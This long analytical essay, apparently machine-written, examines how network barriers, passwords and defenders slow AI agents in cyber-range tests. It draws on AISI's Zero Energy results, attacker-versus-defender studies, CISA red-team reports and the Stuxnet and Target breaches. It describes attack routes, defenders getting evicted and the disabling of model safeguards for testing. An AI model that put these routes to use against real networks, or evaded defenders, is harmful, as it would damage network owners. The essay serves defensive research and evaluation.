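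An infrastructure problem unrelated to the test cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than AISI's budget for The Last Ones. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars, and that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI had spent five months building the range.

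Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a 78 percent chance per run would still succeed in all twelve about 5 percent of the time. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, might succeed where it failed if it had more time, more computing power or a different set-up.

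Still, one OpenAI model failed every attempt and the next succeeded every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a more gradual change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on other tests. The average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent on a set of complete attack scenarios, and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard challenges in a set that uses real software and hardware. Neither model solved any of the latter set's most difficult challenges.

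In a long chain, a moderate improvement at each step can produce an abrupt improvement in the result. An agent that passes each step 80 percent of the time finishes a chain of 30 steps about once in 800 runs. At 99 percent it finishes about three times in four. GPT-5.6 Sol may instead have met one obstacle that it couldn't overcome. AISI reported that both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. If Zero Energy contains a barrier that requires a new technique, a model that can't invent one will fail there however many times it tries.

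This also affects how much protection an owner gets from removing every known weakness. If an agent can develop new methods during an attack for a few hundred dollars in total, a high score on Wang and colleagues' count of unknown flaws would be much less useful to the defender.

Neither money nor time limits such an agent much. The median cost of the whole attack was 168 dollars, less than 1 percent of the 20,000 dollars of staff time that the earlier invented example assigned to a single barrier. Mandiant's median intruder in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, about 22 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. But Mandiant's figure comes mostly from human intruders, who may take more care to avoid notice than these agents had reason to.

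### A start inside the outer barriers

AISI meant the agents to start outside the company, but a misconfigured router in the test range let them reach internal services directly from their starting machine, including the servers that manage accounts. They had no login, but they didn't first have to take over any of the machines that face the outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise", testers' term for letting an attacker start inside a network.

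AISI's agents started past the outer barriers, which in Boulding's terms is like starting a march from a forward base. AISI therefore knows what it took them to cross the login barriers and gain the privileges they needed in the research forest, but not how much the outer barriers would have added.

Suppose an agent can always get past the edge of the company for 20 dollars. The whole attack then costs 188 dollars, and the edge accounts for about a tenth of it. If each attempt at the edge instead costs 100 dollars and works one time in 20, the edge costs 2,000 dollars on average and accounts for more than nine tenths of the 2,168-dollar total. AISI would have recorded the same 168 dollars in both cases. At 20 dollars, the edge is just another barrier on the way in, but at 2,000 it acts like the entry fee in Adamson and Kimbrough's contests, and an attacker who has paid it can go deep for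 very little more.

The Astra models might have passed the edge easily, given what they did afterwards, but some of the runs might also have ended there. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower don't help answer this, because they also start after initial access. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to test starting positions outside and inside the network. The difference in cost between the two would directly measure the outer barriers.

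Diario TI reports that AISI's own review had missed the mistake, even though specialists designed the network to resist attack and spent months on it. The outer barriers were on the plans, like the soft-drink bottler's air gap. One fault in one range is not evidence of how often this happens in real networks, but it shows that counting barriers on a diagram can overstate the access distance.

### What else the test left out

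AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the public versions of these models refuse such work. The costs above therefore apply to someone who already has an unrestricted model. Anyone else would first have to get round the safeguards without the provider noticing, and AISI's figures don't include that.

Zero Energy had automatic protective software but no security team, human or AI, to respond to what it detected. AISI therefore could not observe whether the agents would have escaped a defender's attention or how they would have coped with being evicted. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials from the rest of the system, because the feature worked badly in a simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 or later. Each of these omissions probably made the attack easier than it would be in an equally well-built real network.

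The effect of having no cloud services is harder to judge. Zero Energy's network ran entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI calls unusual today because most organisations rely on cloud services for identity and security. A cloud login service could add a barrier that the agents never faced, but it could also create shortcuts through hidden links between office machines and cloud accounts, like the ones Woods mapped.

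The range was also small and had no real users or accumulated old systems. An agent therefore had far fewer stray credentials to find than an intruder would have in the organisation that Dunagan and colleagues mapped. A larger network would take longer to search but would probably contain more mistakes.

The goal was also narrow, since an agent only had to obtain a protected value that would give it control of the research forest's main administrator account. It did not have to find particular designs, copy them out of the network or cause controlled damage, so the test measured the effort needed to gain access but not the later difficulties that Maschmeyer and Slayton describe.

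Other conditions held the agents back. AISI gave them no internet access. It also says that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could each have improved the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's advice to read its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what the models can do from their starting position in the test, but not for an attack on a defended company from outside, where barriers and defenders that the test lacked could lower the success rate.

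### How the National Cyber Security Centre read the result

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

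These judgements are compatible because they concern different targets. A particular well-run company may have barriers that Zero Energy lacked, but an attacker who will accept any victim only needs some companies to be easier to enter than Zero Energy was. Haigh's estimate is an expert's opinion, since AISI tested no real companies, but it could hold even if the agents are no better than they were in the range.

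He also expected open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027, reasoning that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. If they do, the provider's safeguards will no longer be a barrier, because anyone who downloads a model can remove them. AISI's own comparison makes that date less certain. AISI found a gap of four to seven months, with the longer gap on its ranges, and warned that the measurement didn't predict whether open models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

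The NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It told them to cut unnecessary connections to the internet, protect administrators' accounts, and take old systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them. Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new. The most demanding recommendation was to fix weaknesses in exposed systems within hours, whereas the median repair in Verizon's data took 43 days.

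Diario TI reports that Haigh also said attacks like these would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. If a company's security staff leave at six on Friday evening and return at nine on Monday morning, its network is unattended for 63 hours. The median run of either Astra model would fit within that time.

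## Test networks with several organisations or active defenders

Zero Energy's three directory forests belonged to one company, and no security staff responded to the agents. Two studies from 2026 came closer to testing several organisations and active defenders. They tested the same AI attacker on one organisation's network and on a network shared by two organisations, and added an AI defender to each. If borders between organisations act as distance, the attacker should need more effort on the shared network. If eviction makes effort rise faster with each barrier, as it does in the cost model, a defender should widen that gap.

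### Four hours for one company, 48 for two organisations

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. This model averaged 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Unlike AISI's agents, it started outside the edge firewall and had only the addresses of externally facing systems.

The first network imitates a technology company's, with about 20 machines in seven segments and a single set of Windows accounts. The agent took it over in 4 hours and 11 minutes, by which time it fully controlled 11 of the 13 machines it had found. The second network belongs to a healthcare provider and a government agency, each with its own firewalls and directory forest. It has only about 15 machines in six segments, but the agent needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over both organisations.

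Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the longer time to topology, the way a network's parts connect, because the agent had to find a separate way into each forest. If so, the border between two organisations would be a very long distance. But needing two separate attacks explains only part of the gap. If each organisation had taken as long as the technology company, the total would have been 8 hours and 22 minutes, which leaves almost 40 hours unexplained. In one session the agent took over the healthcare provider in 11 hours and 24 minutes, nearly three times as long as the technology company took, without reaching the agency, although it may have spent some of that time trying.

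The two headline times also measure different things. The 4 hours and 11 minutes come from the better of two attempts, while the 48 hours are the sum of all the sessions, which the researchers also used to compare agent set-ups, such as a single agent and a team with a shared channel. The last session, in which the agent took over both organisations, lasted 22 hours and 18 minutes, about five times as long as the successful session on the first network. The ratio is about the same for the total time on each network, roughly 48 hours against 9 hours and 15 minutes. Comparing only the successful sessions understates the time the agent needed to take over both organisations if its last session built on what earlier ones had found.

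### Passwords and memory

The barriers in the two networks were not equally hard. At the technology company, the agent made every move with factory-set or reused passwords and ordinary administrators' tools, without exploiting any software flaws. The second network had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. A firewall between two organisations may do little to stop an attacker if the passwords behind it are weak, and strong passwords would have slowed the agent inside a single company too.

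Partway through the attack on the second network, the agent cracked an administrator credential that several machines shared, and it could then log in to six machines that it hadn't been able to reach. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call this the most damaging weakness in the scenario. The password was hard to crack, but it gave the agent a shortcut to those machines. The attack would probably have taken much less than 48 hours if the shared password had been weak, and longer if each machine had had a different password, though neither change would have altered the network's topology.

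The length of the attack also hindered the agent. In sessions of more than eight hours, the record of its work approached the limit of what the model can take in at once. The supporting software then summarised the record, losing passwords and findings, and the agent searched some machines again. Saving notes to files reduced the problem but did not end it. This is the closest parallel in these experiments to Boulding's army, which weakens as it marches farther. The 4-hour attack was too short to have this problem, so some of the difference between the two networks may come from the agent's memory. Newer agents may be less affected, since GPT-6 Astra typically worked far longer in Zero Energy and still succeeded.

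Separate forests probably slowed the agent down. But the two networks differ in passwords, protective software and number of owners, and the researchers ran the attack under different conditions on each, so it is impossible to calculate how much of the extra time each cause added.

### Adding a defender

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then repeated the attacks against an AI defender. It had a map of the network, the administrators' passwords, access to the monitoring software and a 30-minute head start. The defender was either a copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant for organisations that can't send their data to an outside provider.

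| Network | Defender | Length of session | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | none | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| One company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 09 min | 6 of 13 |
| One company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | none | about 48 h in total | all 15, plus 1 outside the plan |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

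On the company's network, the Opus defender changed all the domain's passwords and blocked thousands of login guesses. But it left the factory passwords on the monitoring software, whose logs had recorded the new domain passwords, and the attacker took over the domain anyway. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the defender tripled the time to compromise. But they also report that the attacker stole the domain's password data at about four and a half hours, roughly as long as the whole undefended attack took. The defender may therefore have limited how many machines the attacker took over more than it delayed this decisive step.

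The smaller model noticed suspicious connections after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. But it changed no passwords, and four hours into the exercise it accidentally locked itself out of the network. Because the model never evicted the attacker, the attacker still took the same 11 machines as it had with no defender, though this took about half an hour longer.

On the two organisations' network, the Opus defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked its address 16 minutes later. The attacker tried to get back in for about six more hours and failed. Detection and eviction may not explain that failure, however. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, watched the wrong zone and never noticed the attack, yet the attacker still made no progress. The researchers credit the strong passwords and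 other protections already in place.

The defended sessions were also much shorter than the 22-hour session in which the undefended network fell. In the first undefended session, the attacker controlled only three firewalls after 4 hours and 10 minutes, when time ran out. The Opus defender kept the attacker out of even those, but nobody knows what would have happened over 22 hours.

The attacker worked from a single machine, which made it easy to block, whereas a human intruder can rent a new address within minutes. The defender on the second network stopped the attacker at the edge, before it had any progress to lose. These runs therefore didn't test the cost model's steep rise.

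### Guarding one machine or all of them

The same study used MHBench, an open-source platform for building test networks, to test where to put a defender. Each session lasted 60 minutes, and Opus 4.6 was again the attacker. Without a defender, it captured every target in the four smaller networks but only some of the targets in the larger ones. In one network of 30 machines, it captured 20 of 30 targets. The ten it missed were all in the database zone, the deepest part of the network, which it never found the way into.

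The researchers then added defenders to that network and to one with six machines.

| Defence (Opus 4.6 as defender) | Targets captured, 6 machines | Targets captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent at a chokepoint | 4 of 6 | 18, 20 or 21 of 30, depending on where it stood |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

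Defending one point changed little because the attacker had equivalent ways in. The small network had two web servers with the same flaw, and the large one had ten. Guarding one of the ten leaves nine that the attacker can enter with the same method. The ten servers add only one to Wang and colleagues' count of different flaws. Even the small gain in the large network, from 20 targets to 18, came from a defender that locked itself out and made its own server unreachable.

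Defending every machine stopped the attacker completely. A single agent with control over all 30 machines cost 1.31 dollars in model fees, compared with 63 dollars for 30 separate agents. But the defenders in the larger network blocked incoming traffic by default on every machine, which made every server unreachable and therefore useless to customers. At the soft-drink bottler, a defender that shut down the filling line for 12 hours a year would cost as much as the attacks it was meant to prevent.

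The MHBench results measure captured targets and model fees, but not what users lost. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that combines the attacker's reach, the harm to critical machines and the disruption the defender causes. They tested an AI defender against seven attack chains on two ranges with both office computers and industrial equipment. They report that it remained effective against stolen credentials, several attackers at once and repeated compromise. The perfect scores on the 30-machine network would be much worse on such a measure.

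### Twenty more runs on the same two networks

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, again used the company's network and the two organisations' network. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and patient intruder, often one working for a state. They tested whether an AI agent can imitate a particular group well enough to mislead the analysts who identify hackers by their methods. Opus 4.6 played five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, each against both defender models on both networks, for a total of 20 runs. The attacker had about five and a half hours in each run.

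The attacker compromised the company's network in all ten runs, taking between two and twelve machines. On the two organisations' network, all ten runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, though in one the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended. Balassone and colleagues conclude that topology alone determined the winner.

The claim that the split has no exceptions depends on how the researchers labelled two similar runs. In one run on the company's network, the attacker controlled two firewalls and got no further, and the researchers counted this as a win for the attacker. In one run on the other network, the attacker took two machines, but they counted this as a defence because the attacker broke through only after the defender had stopped. Neither run fits the study's own rules, under which a compromise requires control of the domain or at least three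 machines, and a defence allows the loss of at most one. Without these two runs, nine clear wins for the attacker on the company's network and nine clear defences on the other would still be a striking pattern.

The bigger weakness is that the 20 runs covered only two networks, so they provide very little evidence about topology. Repeating the attack with a different imitated group shows that the choice of group didn't matter much. But every run on the second network had both borders and stronger passwords, so their effects can't be separated. The time limit also favoured the defenders. Without any defender, the agent had needed more than 11 hours to take over even one of the two organisations. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer sessions would have changed nothing, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating their scans. But the earlier undefended attack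 succeeded only in a session of more than 22 hours.

They also name replacing the factory passwords on security tools as the most effective defensive action in all 20 runs. On the company's network, the attacker took an average of 4.6 machines against the Opus defender and 9.8 against alias2-mini. They trace the difference mainly to alias2-mini failing to change those passwords. The topology was the same, so changing the passwords roughly halved the attacker's reach without any new border.

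In eight of the ten runs on the company's network, the attacker also took over the software that the defender used to manage its machines. This software can run commands on every machine it manages, so controlling it removes most of the remaining barriers at once. Like the alerts full of passwords that SpecterOps' testers found, it was installed for protection but gave attackers a shortcut.

These two studies are not independent of each other or of commercial interests. The first was written by employees of Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that makes alias2-mini, and of CYBER RANGES, which supplies exercises to armies, governments and businesses and provided both networks. Most of the second study's researchers also work for Alias Robotics, although the paper declares no competing interests. Both companies benefit if customers believe that ordinary test networks have become too easy and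 that a small in-house model can defend a network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say alias2-mini detected the attack on the company's network ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but the times they report, about 20 minutes and two hours, make it six times faster. They also reported its failures in detail, including the lockout, and in the second study they found that it lost twice as many machines.

### Eight networks with decoys

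In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in China published eight test networks with 156 machines, which anyone can download and run. Each network has three to seven segments, and only three to six of its machines lie on the intended route. The rest are decoys or supporting services. An agent starts with only the addresses of the entry points, and has 500 steps and two hours to take over as many machines as it can.

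The best of six systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 31.7 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15 percent, not counting 12 attempts in which it refused to attack. The best agents took over nearly everything in some networks and got no further than the entry point in others.

Giving the agents a map barely helped. GPT-5.5's score rose only from 31.7 to 32.5 percent when it had the list of segments and the machines that connect them, and to 46.3 percent when the researchers also gave it the machines' weaknesses. Most of the agents' difficulty seems to have come from working out which machines they could get into, and then getting in, so distance here was probably not mainly a matter of finding a way between segments.

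In failed attempts, agents wasted many steps on machines with no weakness. They also overlooked passwords and documents on machines they already controlled, which would have opened the next part of the route. Liu and colleagues say a human expert would have searched those machines first. The access distance was short, but the agents didn't notice the shortcut. This suggests that some of the current protection against AI agents comes from their poor judgement, and network owners can't count on that lasting.

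In a separate set of tasks, agents searched 15 real web applications for flaws, and the researchers counted how many actions a visitor would need to reach the page containing each flaw. GPT-5.5 found 35 percent of the flaws two actions deep and 11 percent of those six deep. If the rate fell by the same proportion with each extra action, the drop would be about a quarter each time. Most of those actions don't involve getting past a firewall or a login, however, and the deeper flaws may have been harder to find for other reasons. The result mainly shows that exploring takes effort even when nobody blocks the way.

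Some of the eight networks had antivirus software, decoy services designed to attract intruders, or an AI defender that reacted to failed logins and noisy scans. In some, machines restarted periodically, so an agent could lose access it had already gained. When antivirus software removed their attack code, agents often altered it and regained access. They also set off the decoys repeatedly. The study doesn't compare the same network with and without these defences, so we can't tell how much the defences held the agents back.

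### Agents make a lot of noise

Several of these studies found that agents attract attention. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instructed their attacker to be stealthy, but it still produced thousands of alerts, and they warn that detection would probably be harder in reality than in their tests. In *Synthetic APTs*, the agent used none of the usual methods of hiding from defenders in any of its 20 runs, even though some of the groups it imitated are known for them. The defender took between 8 minutes and more than two hours to detect the attacker, and in four runs it never did.

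How soon a defender noticed the attacker had little to do with the result. The fastest detection on the company's network came at 8 minutes, but the attacker still took all 12 machines. In another run, the defender never noticed anything and lost the whole domain within 84 minutes. The smaller model usually couldn't act on what it noticed.

Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra with its maker, OpenAI, measured evasion separately in a set of short exercises. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 94 to 100 percent in simulated network attacks, from 85 to 100 percent in finding and exploiting flaws, and only from 51 to 52 percent in evasion. The newer model was better at passing barriers but not at staying hidden. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

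In the cost model only failures set off alarms, but a defender can notice successful moves too. Suppose an agent passes every barrier at its first attempt, but each move has a 48 percent chance of being noticed and getting the agent evicted. The same formula then gives an average of about 103 moves to pass six barriers, compared with 6 if nobody is watching. Its predecessor, with a 49 percent chance of being noticed, would need about 114. These numbers are only an illustration, because Irregular's exercises don't measure the chance of going unnoticed on each move. They suggest that a flat evasion score would be good news only for defenders who can respond quickly. The score also comes from one set of exercises with one pair of models, and a later model could improve on it abruptly, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

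### One network with more barriers

No published experiment appears to have taken one network and changed only the number of barriers in it. *RangeFactory* (2026) comes closest. It describes a system for building test networks in which agents have to take over three machines in a row, and it records how far each run gets. Between 24.5 and 47 percent of the runs that gained a foothold failed at a later machine. If the two later hops were equally hard, agents got through each one 73 to 87 percent of the time. At those rates, 15 to 43 percent of runs that gained a foothold would get through six hops after it.

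*RangeFactory* also compares matched networks of different sizes. Enlarging the network around the route reduced the agents' final success moderately, but made them put much more effort into dead-end machines. Neither comparison isolates the effect of barriers, because more machines add places to search, and the third machine on a route can differ from the first in more than its depth. *ZERO-APT* (2026) describes a set-up in which an AI attacker faces an AI defender at three levels of strength, so the defence changes while the barriers stay the same.

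A direct test would use one network, one starting point and one file to copy. The researchers would place zero, two, four or six borders between the starting point and the file, all equally hard to pass, and keep the machines, accounts and passwords the same. In one version, every border would use the same product and the same kind of login, and in another, each border would use a different product and kind of login. The researchers would run both versions with and without a defender who evicts the attacker.

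The cost model predicts that the agent's effort will rise in a straight line with the number of borders when there is no defender, and more and more steeply when a defender also closes the way in. If the agent can reuse what it learns, borders that share a product should take little extra effort after the first, while varied ones should keep adding to the total. A flat line in every version would mean that borders do not act as distance for an AI agent.

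The test would need many runs. If an agent passes each border 87 percent of the time, it should succeed in about 76 percent of runs with two borders and 43 percent with six. Thirty runs of each would usually be enough to detect that difference, but ten could easily miss it. Running all 16 combinations 30 times would take 480 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy cost 168 dollars, and at that price the runs would cost about 81,000 dollars, plus the cost of building the network and running the defender. If the agent succeeded every time, as that model did, the researchers could still compare how many tokens each extra border took.

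They would also have to check which route each agent took. When defenders blocked the attackers in the Alias Robotics tests, some attackers attacked the platform that hosted the network, and the researchers had to declare it off limits. One attacker found the defender's instructions, including administrators' passwords, on a machine they shared. This left it with no barriers to pass, although the network diagram still showed all of them.

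## Intrusions and red-team exercises by people

Researchers choose which barriers go into a cyber range. Real networks also contain forgotten servers, old passwords and employees who answer emails from strangers. People have been breaking into these networks for decades, mostly without the owner's permission but sometimes with it.

A red team is a group of security specialists who imitate real attackers with the system owner's permission. Some of the most detailed public accounts of such tests come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the US government's civilian networks and the country's critical infrastructure. CISA reports where its team got stuck as well as where it got through, which real intruders have no reason to do.

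### Three networks that CISA's red team entered

CISA (2023) describes a three-month test in 2022 of a large infrastructure organisation with sites across the United States. The team found no easy way in among more than three million internet addresses, so it sent tailored emails to seven employees. Two of the employees let the team onto their workstations, which were at different sites. A later round of emails gave the team access to the workstation of someone with administrator rights on a server, and from there it took over the domain controller, the machine that manages Windows accounts.

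In 2023 the team spent about eight months testing a large federal agency, working openly with its defenders for the last three. CISA reports that the team got in through a web server with a known flaw and took over the agency's machines running Solaris, a version of Unix. It couldn't move from there to the Windows machines because it had no Windows login. Meanwhile, an employee opened one of the team's emails, and on a shared drive the team found a former employee's list of passwords for powerful Windows accounts. Two of those passwords were more than eight years old.

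CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a red-team test of about three months at another infrastructure organisation, which runs industrial equipment. Emails to 13 employees failed because a security product unknown to the team blocked the team's programs. The team then found a back door on a public web server, probably left by an outsider who had tested the server earlier. Shared storage behind that server held 61 private keys, which work like passwords for machines.

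| | Multi-site organisation | Federal agency | Plant operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Emails to staff | Unpatched web server; separately, emails to staff | Back door on a web server |
| Windows accounts | Full control | Full control | Full control, about two weeks after entry |
| Furthest reach | Three workstations next to sensitive systems | A machine at a partner's partner | Several sensitive systems and a dashboard for industrial equipment |
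| What it didn't reach | The two sensitive systems themselves | Windows, when starting from Solaris | The network of the industrial equipment |
| When defenders responded | Never, during the main phase | After the team told them, in the fifth month | After the team reported the back door |

In all three tests, the team took over the server that manages Windows accounts. CISA says this isn't unusual in its tests, and that few defenders can secure and monitor that server quickly. An intruder who controls it can act as almost any employee, so it is the largest shortcut in each of these networks.

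### Which borders held

The multi-site organisation had firewalls between its sites and within them. The firewall rules varied, so the team had to keep changing its methods. But the team controlled the central software management server, which the firewalls allowed to connect to its counterparts at all the other sites. One site also had a private zone that only domain controllers could connect to. The team controlled those too, so it went through them.

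The red team couldn't get into one of the two sensitive systems because it required a second proof of identity besides the password, which the team didn't have. CISA says the test ended before the team could try possible ways around this. The team also had a plan for the other system that it considered viable, but ran out of time to carry it out. These barriers held for the rest of the three-month test, but they might not have held for a year.

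At the federal agency, only a password separated the Solaris systems from the Windows ones. Once the team had a Windows login, it showed that it could move between the two without anyone noticing, so no firewall had been in the way. CISA thinks a real attacker could probably have crossed from Solaris by guessing passwords for long enough, because several Windows accounts had weak ones. The team found it easier to get into Windows from outside the agency by tricking an employee.

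Password strength also differed greatly among the three organisations. The team tried to crack the passwords of 610 service accounts, which programs use to log in, at the multi-site organisation and 115 at the plant operator, and failed every time. At the federal agency and its partners, it quickly cracked weak passwords. Strong passwords didn't ultimately protect the first two organisations, but CISA says they slowed the team's movement early in the test.

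Segmentation succeeded most clearly at the plant operator. The organisers gave the team four groups of addresses to reach, and it got into three. It never found a route to the fourth, which held the industrial equipment. But the operator's employees need to monitor that equipment, and the team took over some of their workstations. On one it found a stored password that let it open a status and alarm display. CISA (2024), in its public notice of the test, describes this as compromising a human-machine interface, the dashboard from which people watch or control industrial equipment. The team had little time left and didn't pursue this access, and it found no way to take over the equipment itself.

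So the border stopped an intruder who tried to cross it directly, but an employee's ordinary login gave a way partly around it. At the soft-drink bottler, the intruder would be unable to reach the filling line's controller but could read its alarms from a supervisor's desk.

### Into partner organisations

The federal agency's Windows network trusted those of several partner organisations so that staff could work across them. After taking over the agency's network, the team used one of these trust links to enter a partner's network. There it cracked the password of an account, but the account had too few rights for the team to go any further.

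The partner, however, had its own trust link with another organisation. The team used the login to find a powerful account there, again with a weak password, and took over a machine with it. The agency might never have thought of this organisation as a neighbour. Dacier and colleagues' privilege graph contains the same kind of chain, but between users.

The border between the agency and its first partner still hindered the team, which got stuck there because it lacked the necessary rights. We can't say how much more effort a stranger would have needed to attack the last organisation from the internet. CISA says that people rarely test routes like this because different organisations own the networks and legal agreements get in the way. A red team hired by one company can't normally attack its suppliers, so most tests will miss the shortcuts between organisations even if they find every shortcut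 inside the company.

### What defenders did about it

Near the end of the exercise at the multi-site organisation, the team took 13 deliberately conspicuous actions to see who would respond, such as creating an administrator account and sending out a gigabyte of fake sensitive data. Ten drew no reaction. According to CISA's list, somebody isolated a machine after one of the others, antivirus software deleted a harmful file after another, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. CISA's statement in its summary that the organisation detected nothing, even then, is therefore slightly unfair.

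The plant operator is the only one of the three whose defenders fought back during the main phase. The red team reported the back door right after using it, because a real attacker could have found it too. The defenders took the affected website off the internet but left the server running. A week later they declared an incident, and over several weeks they removed the team from its machines until it controlled only four. CISA says this delayed the team's access to many sensitive systems and forced it to spend significant time rebuilding its position.

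In the cost model, eviction makes depth a serious obstacle only if it sends the attacker back to the start. To avoid this, the team hid in a different way on each of its first four Linux machines, so that finding one would not lead the defenders to the rest. It also kept a presence on old machines with no monitoring software, where nobody found it during the test. The defenders might have removed it completely with more time, but the organisers told them to stop so that the test could continue.

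To remove the team from one important server, the defenders would have had to shut that server down, which would have taken hundreds of other systems offline. Defenders facing such an outage may well leave an intruder in place for a while.

At the federal agency, a partial eviction failed to remove the red team. A system administrator spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on the Solaris machines without telling the agency's security staff. The red team saw the investigation from inside the network, reinstalled its tools under a different name and carried on.

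### Five steps through AISI's own cloud

AISI has run a smaller test of this kind on itself, with AI models doing much of the work. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an attack on a copy of the cloud platform that AISI's researchers use. The copy had the same defences as the original but no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to get at other people's work.

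One model found a five-step route that let an ordinary user reach other users' data without those users clicking on anything. The tokens cost less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since closed it.

The five steps cost no more than 30 pounds each on average, or 150 pounds in total, which looks like a very flat gradient. At a hypothetical rate of 100 pounds an hour, that would pay for an hour and a half of a human tester's time. But the figure leaves out the staff who spent two weeks setting up the tests and checking the results. It also covers only one successful search, so we can't tell from it how many searches would fail. The tokens for the whole project, which used several models and three methods, cost less than 1,000 pounds.

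The model started with an ordinary researcher's access, already past the network's outer edge and the login, so the exercise tested the barriers between colleagues. Nobody tried to remove the model. A basic alerting product detected nothing, while a more advanced one flagged some of the activity, including repeated attempts to use other credentials.

Dunagan and colleagues needed several person-years to build the systems that collected data for their map of one organisation. If a search for a single bad route now costs a few hundred pounds, an owner can afford to repeat it every month. AISI warns, though, that asking a model to read the source code, the easiest method to start, produced many false or exaggerated reports and took the most human time in the end.

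### The air gap at Natanz

Stuxnet is the best-known case of malware crossing an air gap. It damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant, whose control systems were not connected to the internet. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, reported that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakages would explain. They called their assessment preliminary and treated Stuxnet as a possible cause.

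To get Stuxnet across the plant's air gap, somebody only had to carry it in, knowingly or not. The security company Symantec traced the infections it had recorded back to five organisations with a presence in Iran, and Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, concluded that the attackers had targeted contractors with legitimate access to the plant. The contractors brought their laptops and drives in as part of their normal work, which gave the attackers a way around the plant's firewalls, however many it had.

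Most of Stuxnet's development cost seems to have gone on hiding the attack, not on crossing into the plant's network. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes an estimate, apparently Langner's, that hiding it took well over half of the cost. The builders needed a working copy of a group of centrifuges to test the attack on. If this is right, less than half of the budget was left for everything else, including the intelligence about the plant, the code that did the damage and the crossing. The estimate is one expert's reading of the code, since nobody has published the accounts.

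Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued in 2013 that Stuxnet is evidence against the usual view that cyber attacks are cheap and easy. He thought that the complexity of turning code into a weapon makes offence harder and defence more feasible than people generally appreciate, and that such weapons slightly favour strong states over weak ones. His argument concerns the difficulty of the task. A state that only wanted to copy a document from the same plant could have used the same contractors without building a replica of the centrifuges.

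But the gap did make the task harder indirectly. Once Stuxnet was inside, its makers couldn't reliably correct it from outside, so they had to build in all the information it needed. They had to learn beforehand how the plant's equipment worked, and get that information out across the same gap the program later crossed to get in. Symantec's researchers dated the first signs of the project to 2005, about four years before Iran replaced the centrifuges. An intruder with a live connection could have learned much about the equipment after getting in.

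Reviewing Slayton's article for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Brandon Valeriano contrasted the enormous operation with the "rather cheap" security of an isolated plant. The comparison favours the defender on budget, but it doesn't show how much of the attacker's spending was due to the isolation, and the defender still lost the centrifuges.

### A contractor's login and a vendor's tokens

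Two well-documented breaches show how far a third party's access can take an intruder.

In November 2013, thieves broke into the network of the American retailer Target with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, which used it for billing, contracts and project management. According to a March 2014 report by US Senate staff, the thieves entered on 12 November and were testing their card-stealing program on a few tills by 15 November. By the end of the month, the program was on most of the tills. The thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information about as many as 70 million customers.

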